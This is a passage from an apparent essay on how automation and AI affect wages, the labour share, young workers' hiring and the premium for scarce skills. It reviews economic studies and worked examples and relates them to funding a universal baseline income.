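In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. A town that made cars was much more exposed to industrial robots than a town full of insurance offices. American factories might buy robots because local workers were hard to find, which would confuse cause and effect, so the economists predicted each industry's robot use from that industry's robot use in Europe. They estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults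 with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Losses were nearly twice as large in the places that got the robots, because much of the benefit from cheaper goods went to buyers elsewhere.

Robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs, or less than 0.3 percent of American employment. This was a small loss nationally, although it was a serious problem for some towns.

Their 2022 paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, covers a much wider range of machines and software. They divided Americans into 500 groups by age, sex, education and ethnicity, and calculated how much of each group's work in 1980 consisted of routine tasks in industries that later automated. The groups that lost the most tasks fell furthest behind in pay. Automation accounted for between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in relative wages up to 2016. They estimate that it cut the real pay of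 men who had not finished high school by 8.8 percent.

Trade and weaker unions hurt many of the same people as automation did. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for both, but nobody can perfectly separate the three effects over 36 years.

In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo modelled how automation affects the owners of wealth. They assumed that firms have to keep paying savers more to attract extra capital. In their model, automation therefore permanently raises the return on wealth. People with large fortunes get richer faster, and wages at the bottom can stagnate while the economy grows. Many other economic models give workers the lasting gains, because they assume that savers eventually supply all the capital firms want at the old rate of return. The three economists fitted their model to American data, so it shows how owners could have gained at workers'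 expense but does not directly measure how much they did.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and four co-authors offered a different explanation for the falling labour share. Using American census records of firms from 1982 to 2012, they found that the share of income the typical firm paid in wages stayed about the same. But customers had moved to very productive large firms, which spend a smaller share on wages. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income in wages and another pays 40 percent. If their incomes are equal, the combined labour share is 55 percent. If the second firm grows until it earns four-fifths of their combined income, the labour share falls to 46 percent, though neither firm has changed the share it pays in wages.

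The two explanations overlap, because large firms can often afford to automate more. AI may strengthen both. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes research by Babina and colleagues on American firms that invested heavily in AI. Those firms grew faster in sales and employment, but the gains went mainly to firms that were already large.

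### Sixty years of slow wage growth

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of workers waiting a long time for their share of the gains. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. If wages had kept pace, a worker in 1840 would have earned about 30 percent more. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123 percent while output per worker rose 90 percent.

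Allen argues that the new factories and growing cities needed enormous amounts of capital. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high profits, and they reinvested enough of them to end the shortage. Wages then caught up. Other historians give more weight to rapid population growth and the long wars with France. Gregory Clark, using different price data, found that wages grew faster than Allen estimates.

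Allen's account supports both sides of the argument over a baseline. Sixty years is longer than a working life, so many people who lived through the change never saw its benefits. But if profits paid for the investment that later raised wages, a heavy tax on profits might have delayed that increase.

### What buyers gained

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology innovators keep, using data on American business from 1948 to 2001. Profits rose only slightly when productivity jumped, which suggests that innovators kept little of the value they created. He estimated that they capture about 7 percent of an innovation's value at first, then lose about a fifth of that advantage each year as rivals copy them, and keep 2.2 percent over the innovation's whole life.

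Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital, so a firm that buys ordinary computers and earns a normal return on them does not count as an innovator, even if it replaces half its staff. His estimate can therefore be correct even if capital's share of income is rising.

In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of generative AI to its American users. They asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up these tools for a month, and the average was $98. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, while the main suppliers earned about $7 billion from the tools.

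This probably overstates what users would be willing to pay, because people tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Users also don't receive the benefit as money, so they can't use it to pay rent. Investors paid for part of the benefit, since AI companies have been spending more than they earn.

### How both findings can be true

Suppose accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns a year at 200 each. Software then does nearly all the work, and competition forces the price down to 52. The accountants who lose this work eventually find other jobs that pay less.

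| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers pay for the returns | 200,000 | 52,000 | 148,000 saved |
| Accountants' pay for tax work | 160,000 | 10,000 | −150,000 |
| Their pay in other jobs | 0 | 100,000 | +100,000 |
| Normal return to owners of capital | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| The inventor's extra profit | 0 | 2,000 | +2,000 |

The net gain is 100,000, of which the inventor keeps 2 percent, close to Nordhaus's estimate. The labour share in tax work falls from 80 percent to 19 percent, and the accountants lose 50,000 a year. Each buyer saves 148, while an accountant may lose her career. The buyers could compensate the accountants in full and still be 98,000 better off, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

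Real wages already account for the prices of what workers buy, so cheaper goods can't be added to Allen's figures as an extra benefit. British cotton cloth became much cheaper, but poor families spent most of their money on food. Free services such as chatbots can count as an extra benefit, because wage statistics mostly leave them out.

The example also shows a difficulty with funding a baseline from AI profits. When more of AI's benefits reach people through low prices, there is less profit to tax. The inventor's 2,000 could not cover the accountants' loss even at a tax rate of 100 percent. If she had no competitors and charged 190, she would make 140,000 in extra profit, which could easily cover the loss, but buyers would save only 10 each.

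Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made competition central to his November 2026 speech on AI and inequality. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said that competing AI companies could turn the technology into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as happened with the internet. He also described an alternative in which a few companies win and their owners take most of the gains.

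### The labour share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put American workers' share of business output at 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Its index for the third quarter, published as *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), implies a further fall to about 52.4 percent. If the share were still 60 percent and output were the same, average pay would be about 14 percent higher.

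International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives a lower figure of 49.6 percent for the third quarter, along with a record share for corporate profits. That figure is employees' pay as a share of national income, while the bureau's figure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

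Most of the fall in the labour share happened before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the bureau's series from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. For most of the time since 2010, the share was between about 54 and 57 percent. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists still disagree about how much of the long decline to attribute to automation, to workers' weaker bargaining power and to changes in how businesses record their income. Changes in recording matter because an owner who takes her earnings as profit instead of salary lowers the measured labour share without changing anyone's income.

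Workers as a group got none of the latest year's productivity gain as higher real pay. Output per hour rose 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), while real hourly pay fell 0.1 percent. Hourly pay rose roughly 3.6 percent in dollars, but consumer prices rose slightly faster.

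AI is not to blame for all of this. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). A year of high inflation can also hold back real pay, regardless of automation.

In *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (2025), Andrea Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini found that whenever a European region's AI patenting doubled, its labour share fell by between 0.5 and 1.6 percent. From an average of 52 percent, that is a fall of about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. The data begin in 2000 and end before ChatGPT appeared, so the findings concern older kinds of AI. Patents also show where people invent AI, which may not be where employers use it.

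### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through June 2026. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, measured by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. AI had not caused mass unemployment by that date. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6 percent since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

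People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15 percent. (The 16 percent that Tawil cites comes from an earlier version, which used a different method.) Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

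Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, with no sign that they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed, though the records omit bonuses and shares, which are important in many exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on whether people ask its AI, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where Claude mostly helped. This fits the task model well, in which AI displaces people when it takes over whole tasks and can raise demand for them when it makes them better at their own tasks.

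But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated effect for the most exposed fifth falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. Young graduates may have fared worse for another reason, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be replacing what graduates learn. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2 points and might have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The payroll sample has too many large firms, so the gap may be smaller in the country as a whole.

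Critics suggested that higher interest rates had caused the decline, since rates began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The three economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates reduce employment generally but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell most in exposed jobs. Their August update supports this reply, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept growing after rates fell.

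A better objection is that young people in exposed industries fell behind by similar amounts in earlier downturns, long before generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026) used government data to make the same kind of comparison for those periods in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. After allowing for what happened to older workers and to other industries, young people in exposed industries fell behind by about 16 percent in the recent period, compared with about 15 and 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time their employment held steady or grew. That makes an ordinary downturn a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't prove that AI is responsible.

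### Comparing employers who use AI with those who don't

If AI is the cause, employers who use it should have cut entry-level hiring more than those who don't. Researchers can test this unusually well in Denmark, where they can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. It then compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT arrived.

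By December 2024, chatbot use had not measurably changed earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, which suggests that employers' own use of AI was not the reason.

Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't would miss two possible effects. Employers that haven't adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because they expect it to do that work soon. AI could also hurt workers at these firms by helping rivals take their customers. The records end in 2024, and AI that can complete long tasks by itself has spread mainly since then.

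Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, reached a different result with 154 million employment records from 41 countries. At foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI, the junior share of the workforce fell relative to comparable branches, but mainly because these branches employed a larger number of senior people. On this evidence, experienced workers have gained more than junior workers have lost.

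The French pattern lies between the two. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer permanent contracts were ending as well, so people who already had jobs were keeping them. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from employment elsewhere.

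Unemployment among new graduates has not yet surged. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent American graduates' unemployment was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers, relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure had not risen significantly either. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), also found no clear link between AI use and employment. These results are compatible with fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who works in a café after failing to find an office job counts as employed.

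Freelancers have had less protection than employees, because a client can stop buying illustrations immediately, whereas an employer usually has other work to give its staff. Marciniak cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou which found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI, including some with the best records, lost work and earnings after ChatGPT and AI image generators appeared.

### Who has gained from AI so far

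*Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the Danish study, estimated that chatbots saved an average of 3 percent of work time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Little of this saving became higher pay. In the 2026 version, 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Employers therefore seem to have received most of the gain at first, though competition may have forced them to pass some of it on to customers.

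Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few switched to raise the average. Chatbots may not have caused the whole difference, because people who were about to move to a better job may have been more inclined to try new tools.

Users have gained a useful and often free service, employers have gained some working time, and experienced workers have kept their jobs. Young people trying to enter exposed occupations are the most likely losers. Shareholders receive a record share of income, but most of the increase came before generative AI.

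### What this means for a baseline

The employment figures do not yet justify replacing most people's wages. The historical studies better support protecting people during long transitions, because automation's losses fell heavily on particular towns and on workers with little schooling, and often lasted for years. Compensating those people directly, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, would cost far less than paying everyone.

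People harmed by AI are hard to identify. Even with millions of payroll records, economists still can't say whether AI or something else has kept young people out of jobs exposed to AI. An official couldn't determine whether AI was why a particular graduate didn't get an interview, so benefits reserved for people harmed by AI would miss many of them. A universal baseline avoids this problem because nobody has to prove why they need it. Ordinary unemployment support also avoids it if people who have never had a job can claim it.

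The past may also be a poor guide to AI that can do most tasks. In the ten-task example, total wages stayed at 60 when machines took one of the six human tasks and output grew by 20 percent. If machines took five of the six, output would have to grow sixfold to keep total wages at 60. If they took all six, no amount of growth would preserve wages, which is how Growiec and colleagues arrive at a capital share near 100 percent.

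Wages recovered in the past largely because new tasks appeared that machines couldn't do. The British workers Allen studied also benefited as capital accumulated, because every new factory needed people to run it. A new data centre running AI that could do people's jobs would instead compete with them for work.

New tasks are still appearing. In Denmark, about 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 8 percent of those whose employers did not. Much of this new work is checking what the AI produces and fitting it into office routines. More reliable AI would need less checking, so some of these tasks may not last as long as the jobs that earlier machines created.

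## Whether scarce skills will keep their price

People who want more than the basic provision will have to sell something that others pay extra for. Many skills are well paid today partly because machines can't do the same work, but AI keeps changing what machines can do.

### Why some skills pay more than others

Acemoglu and colleagues' rule was that expertise pays well only if it is both necessary and scarce. It must also have no cheaper substitute. AI mainly adds cheap substitutes, so a skill's price can collapse even if demand stays strong and the skill stays just as rare among people.

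Suppose a translator of technical patents needs ten hours for each document. Ordinary work pays 20 an hour, but she earns 60 because few people can do her job, so she charges 600 per document. Then a company starts selling AI translations that buyers consider just as good, and it keeps cutting the price.

| Price of an AI translation | What she can charge | Her hourly pay | Premium over ordinary work |
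|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 600 | 60 | 40 |
| 600 | 600 | 60 | 40 |
| 400 | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | Too little to be worth her time | 20, in another job | 0 |

The patent translator has lost her premium, even though nobody else has learned to translate patents and companies need as many translations as before. She also gets little warning, because AI doesn't affect her pay until it costs less than she does. If AI takes over ordinary work as well, she won't be able to earn even the 20 that work paid.

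Rarity among people therefore does little to protect a skill's price. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few people could ever have settled such a question. Most mathematicians earn their living partly by teaching, so their pay may hold up for a while, but the difficulty of their research no longer guarantees it.

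### Which part of the job the machine takes

Most jobs combine several skills, and a machine may replace only some of them. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Almost anyone can do the easy tasks, so entry to the occupation depends on the hard ones. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, pay rises because the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify. Pay falls when a machine takes over the hard tasks, since more people can then do the job.

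Their two main examples, which Imas borrowed, are bookkeepers and stock clerks. Computers took over the easy part of bookkeeping and the hard part of stock-keeping. The pay figures below are in constant dollars.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
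| Stock and inventory clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Multiplying the number of jobs by hourly pay changes which occupations appear to have done well. Bookkeepers' combined hourly earnings were about 5 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980, while stock clerks' more than doubled. The bookkeepers' premium grew, but half a million fewer people received it. A proposal that expects people to supplement a baseline with income from scarce skills therefore depends as much on how many people can do so as on the size of the premium.

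Two occupations can't prove a theory, and online shopping created many of the new warehouse jobs, so Autor and Thompson tested 303 American occupations, comparing official descriptions of their tasks from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, because descriptions of specialised work use uncommon words that belong to one field. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a plain-language essay on the same research, reports that wages rose 18 percent where the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation. Employment in such occupations tended to fall. They concede that another possible reason for the fall is that more productive workers met all the demand.

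Under this theory, AI can affect people with the same job title differently. Routine code is the easy part of a senior software engineer's work, so an AI that writes it leaves her more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing code that works is the hard part and the main thing an employer was paying for. AI that diagnoses illness could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, who could then take on work the law now reserves for doctors. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist this, although patients in places without specialists would benefit.

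### The experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most

Early experiments suggested that AI would make expertise less scarce by helping non-experts perform better. Marciniak summarises two of the best known. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work 18 percent better. The weaker writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents became only a little faster and did slightly worse work.

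AI could shrink the pay premium for expertise if it helps beginners more than experts. If an expert solves 12 problems an hour and a beginner solves 8, an employer who cares only about output would pay the expert up to 50 percent more. If AI lifts the beginner to 11 and the expert to 12.5, that maximum premium would fall to about 14 percent.

Neither experiment measured whether this happened. Both used AI from 2023 or earlier and studied people who already had the work, so they can't show whom an employer would hire next. The advantage may not last either, because a beginner who performs like an expert with AI has a valuable job only as long as the work still requires a person. Autor and Thompson point to chess and Go, in which teams of people and computers briefly beat both the best people and the best computers, until the computers improved so much that human help no longer improved their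 play. They think customer service may be going the same way.

### Senior and junior workers since 2025

Payroll records show employers hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI and keeping their experienced staff, even though AI helped beginners most in experiments. The two results are compatible. The experiments compared beginners who had AI with beginners who didn't, whereas an employer can choose between a beginner with AI and a senior employee who uses AI to also do the beginner's work.

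Autor and Thompson predicted that AI would let people with less training into engineering, lowering starting pay for junior engineers and possibly creating more jobs. So far, young people in occupations exposed to AI have instead had fewer jobs at much the same base pay. For a time after ChatGPT appeared, the base pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid engineers, which would raise the average for those who remained. Employers are also slow to change wages, so the forecast could still come true. Among new hires, starting pay for the young had no clear relationship with exposure to AI, while older recruits in exposed jobs got slightly larger increases.

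Experience seems to be the scarce skill for now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Young people's employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge matters most, but that pattern was not significant after the same adjustment, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

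Tacit knowledge used to be safe from automation because programmers had to spell out every step for a computer, and experts often can't explain how they do their work. Modern AI learns from examples, so Autor and Thompson believe it has largely overcome this barrier. Experience is therefore less reliable protection than the employment figures suggest, and it has already failed to protect freelancers with strong records. But if companies train few juniors now, experienced people will be rarer in ten years, and their pay could rise steeply if AI still can't replace them. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and arrangements like medical residencies to fill some of the training gap.

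### What employers pay for AI skills

Many people hope that working with AI will be the next scarce skill, and the advertised pay premium looks large. PwC, a consultancy, put it at 25 percent globally in 2024, 57 percent in 2025 and 62 percent in 2026, according to Success (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Splitting the Job Market in Two, PwC Study Shows* (2026) reported that jobs asking for specific AI skills grew almost eight times as fast as the whole job market in 2025. It also reported that PwC named radiologists and recruiters among the jobs in which AI adds to human skills.

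Other estimates are much lower. The job-data company Lightcast found that American job advertisements that listed AI skills offered 28 percent more pay, or about $18,000 a year, according to Entrepreneur's *You Can Get Paid $18,000 More a Year By Adding AI Skills*. Researchers at Oxford found a premium of 23 percent in more than 10 million British advertisements, as one of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026). Gizmodo compares that figure with premiums of 13 percent for a master's degree and 33 percent for a PhD.

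The most common AI skill in Lightcast's advertisements was using ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Most office workers could learn this quickly, so it is unlikely to be worth $18,000 a year. More likely, employers ask for it mostly in jobs that already paid well. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, reduced this problem by comparing Lightcast advertisements for the same detailed occupation and industry, in the same county and year.

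| Comparison | Extra pay |
|---|---|
| People with and without AI skills, 27 countries | 62% |
| Advertisements that do and don't ask for AI skills, Lightcast | 28% |
| Advertisements that do and don't ask for AI skills, Britain | 23% |
| Similar American advertisements, skills for building AI | About 9% |
| Similar American advertisements, skills for using AI | About 4% |

The same problem probably inflates the premium of around 150 percent that PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports for AI skills in American consumer businesses. PwC attributes the premium to the scarcity of such skills there. But in a supermarket chain, the people with AI skills mostly work at head office, while the people without them mostly work in the shops.

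Even the 4 percent may not last, because a skill stops earning extra once everyone has it. More than 60 percent of the companies that Payscale surveyed had changed their job listings to ask for AI skills, but many were unwilling to pay more for them, according to CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium*. Reading and typing once earned extra too, but employers now expect both without paying more.

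The skills needed to build AI are more likely to stay scarce. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which human labour produces AI. As AI improves, pay grows faster than the economy for people essential to building it, while pay falls for people it can replace. Pay for others, such as doctors and teachers, grows in line with the economy.

One surprising result is that, while AI and the people it can replace still do the same jobs, the ratio of AI builders' pay to those people's pay depends only on how productive AI is. If building AI relies equally on both groups, for example, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio. Training more engineers would make AI more plentiful, but it would not narrow the gap. This result assumes that AI will always need people to build it. If AI could build better AI alone, the builders would become replaceable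 too.

### A ceiling on what any skill can earn

Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, considers the extreme case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute (the processing power of computer chips). Human work would still have value, because a person who does a task frees the compute that would have done it. But nobody would pay her more than that compute is worth.

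Once AI can do all of a worker's tasks, her hourly pay can be at most A × C, where A is what a unit of compute can produce in its best use and C is the number of units needed to copy an hour of her work. For example, if an hour of legal work takes 50 units to copy and each unit can produce goods worth 2, a lawyer who used to earn 300 an hour will earn at most 100. The other 200 was a premium for the scarcity of her skills.

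More efficient AI lowers the ceiling on the lawyer's pay only if it becomes efficient at legal work faster than at other work. If engineers halve the compute needed for legal work alone, she earns at most 50. If they halve it for every kind of work, each unit of compute produces goods worth 4, and her ceiling stays at 100.

Now suppose an economy has 100 workers like her, and the stock of compute keeps growing.

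| Units of compute | Income from compute | Total wages | Hourly pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 95,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 995,000 | 1,990,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

In Restrepo's model, pay stays the same even if output grows a hundredfold. Workers are not poor in absolute terms, but their skills no longer earn them a share of growth.

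People in this economy would earn the most by doing work that requires the most compute from AI, which may not be the work people find difficult. Restrepo counts the energy and computing that machines use for physical tasks, so a plumber who crawls under old houses could have a higher maximum wage than a mathematician.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't. AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. This protects plentiful, cheap labor more than scarce skills. If a robot host would cost a restaurant 90 an hour, and so many people want the job that they accept 40, the restaurant keeps its human hosts.

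### How much the ceiling depends on its assumptions

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that enough compute can make up for any lack of a human touch. He asks whether someone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, never tired and knew the patient perfectly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that people watch athletes for human struggle and achievement, so a faster robot would not be a substitute for a sprinter, however much compute it used.

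Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. Thompson and colleagues doubt this because today's workers already use partly automated systems, and could end up worse off than they are now even if they were better off than with no automation at all. Restrepo accepts that his argument can fail if people and AI compete for another limited resource. In Growiec and colleagues' model, workers lost 96 percent of their pay because they had to compete with AI for the machines they needed.

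Finally, the ceiling has no effect while AI is expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of visual inspection tasks, in which people would stay cheaper than AI for decades even if the cost of automating the tasks halved every year. During the transition, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn very large premiums, but Restrepo warns that those premiums could vanish suddenly if a new algorithm, rather than a gradual increase in compute, makes automation possible. Whether ten years of training for such a field pays off therefore depends on when that happens.

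### Work that people want a person to do

Imas rejects the assumption that a good enough copy will always satisfy buyers. He uses the term "relational sector" for jobs in which the person is part of the product. His argument starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Machines made food cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on other things. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts between industries. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much higher for dining out, entertainment and education.

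Imas thinks demand for these things is especially hard to satisfy because part of their appeal is that other people can't have them. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some participants, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. In a study with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21 percent if AI had been involved, because bidders seemed to feel that AI could always make another.

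The experiments support a premium for human art better than one for human care, because patients don't value a nurse more when other patients have none. The desire to own what others can't could also be satisfied without human work, for example by a house with a rare view, and the money would then go to a landowner.

Philip Trammell, who wrote with Ho about control over capital, raised a different objection in the comments on Imas's essay. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers receive close to zero percent of total spending. Trammell attributes this to inventors, who keep creating new things to buy, such as cars and video games, that absorb the extra money. Billionaires' purchases today are therefore a poor guide to what everyone would buy if AI made them as rich,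 because AI would also bring many new products.

This is a strong objection for musicians and craftspeople. It is weaker for teaching and care, which have taken a growing share of spending as countries got richer. But families had no machine that could teach a child or nurse a parent, so we can't tell from that growth whether they wanted a person or had no alternative. A better test would be a service where buyers agree that AI is at least as good and can see the price difference. If most still pay extra for a person, Imas is right about that service.

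### When one person can serve everyone

Among people whose work buyers do prefer, the rewards can be extremely unequal. Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one, so audiences want the best performer they can get, and recordings let that performer reach millions at almost no extra cost.

Suppose each of 100,000 listeners wants one album. They value the best singer's album at 11 and the second-best singer's at 10, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if the second-best singer cuts his price almost to zero, the best singer can charge almost 1 more than he does and still win every listener. She earns nearly 100,000 and he earns nothing, although listeners value her album only 10 percent more than his. If they value a free AI album at 10.50, she can charge only about 0.50, and her income halves. If they value the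 AI album at 11, she has to rely on listeners who care that a human is singing.

Rosen noted that the United States had only about 200 full-time comedians, perhaps fewer than in the days of vaudeville, and that at most a few hundred soloists could make a living playing any one classical instrument. AI could further concentrate work among a few people, for example by letting a popular teacher give lessons in every language at once. Everyone below the top would also have to compete with AI itself, which can serve unlimited customers. Computers have been better than the best chess players since the late 1990s, and people still follow human champions, but only a small number of players make a good living from that interest.

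A cellist who plays at weddings is in a different position, because the best cellist in the world can't take all her bookings. Nobody can be at two weddings at once, which leaves work for many cellists but also limits each of them to the hours in a week.

### How many people could still earn a premium

By Imas's count, nearly 50 million of roughly 160 million American workers are already in the categories he considers relational. Many of them are childcare workers, waiters and hotel staff. Customers usually want a person in these jobs, yet the jobs are among the lowest-paid in the country. Customers' preference for a person creates jobs, but those jobs pay a premium only if few people can do them.

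Automation elsewhere would increase competition for these jobs. If another 25 million people moved into relational work and spending on it rose by 20 percent, average pay would fall by 20 percent. To employ everyone in relational work at today's pay, spending on it would have to more than triple. That could happen if AI made most households much richer, but not if nearly all the new income went to a few owners who already had every service they wanted.

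| Why the skill is scarce | Who benefits | How many could earn a premium under full automation | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences want the best human | Athletes, performers, famous artists | A few hundred or thousand in each field | New entertainment that people prefer |
| Clients value a particular person | Trusted therapists, tutors, craftspeople | Perhaps millions, most with a modest premium | Many newcomers, or clients who accept AI |
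| The law requires a qualified human | Judges, some doctors | As many as the law allows | A change in the law |
| AI can't yet do the work | AI researchers, experienced professionals | None | Better or cheaper AI |

The figures for the first two groups are rough guesses, and the "none" follows from the definition of full automation. Most of today's well-paid professionals are in the last row. Before full automation, they could do very well, and there could be many of them. Afterwards, probably only a minority would earn much more than other workers through skill. Many others might still add to a baseline through ordinary human work, which is a more modest promise than higher incomes for scarce skills.

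The pay premium that comes from legal protection would be the easiest for a government to preserve, but the public would pay for it. If only a doctor may approve a prescription that an AI could write safely, part of her income is economic rent, which she earns only because the law excludes the AI. Higher pay for nurses, teachers and carers would also make universal basic provision more expensive, because they provide many of the services it would guarantee.

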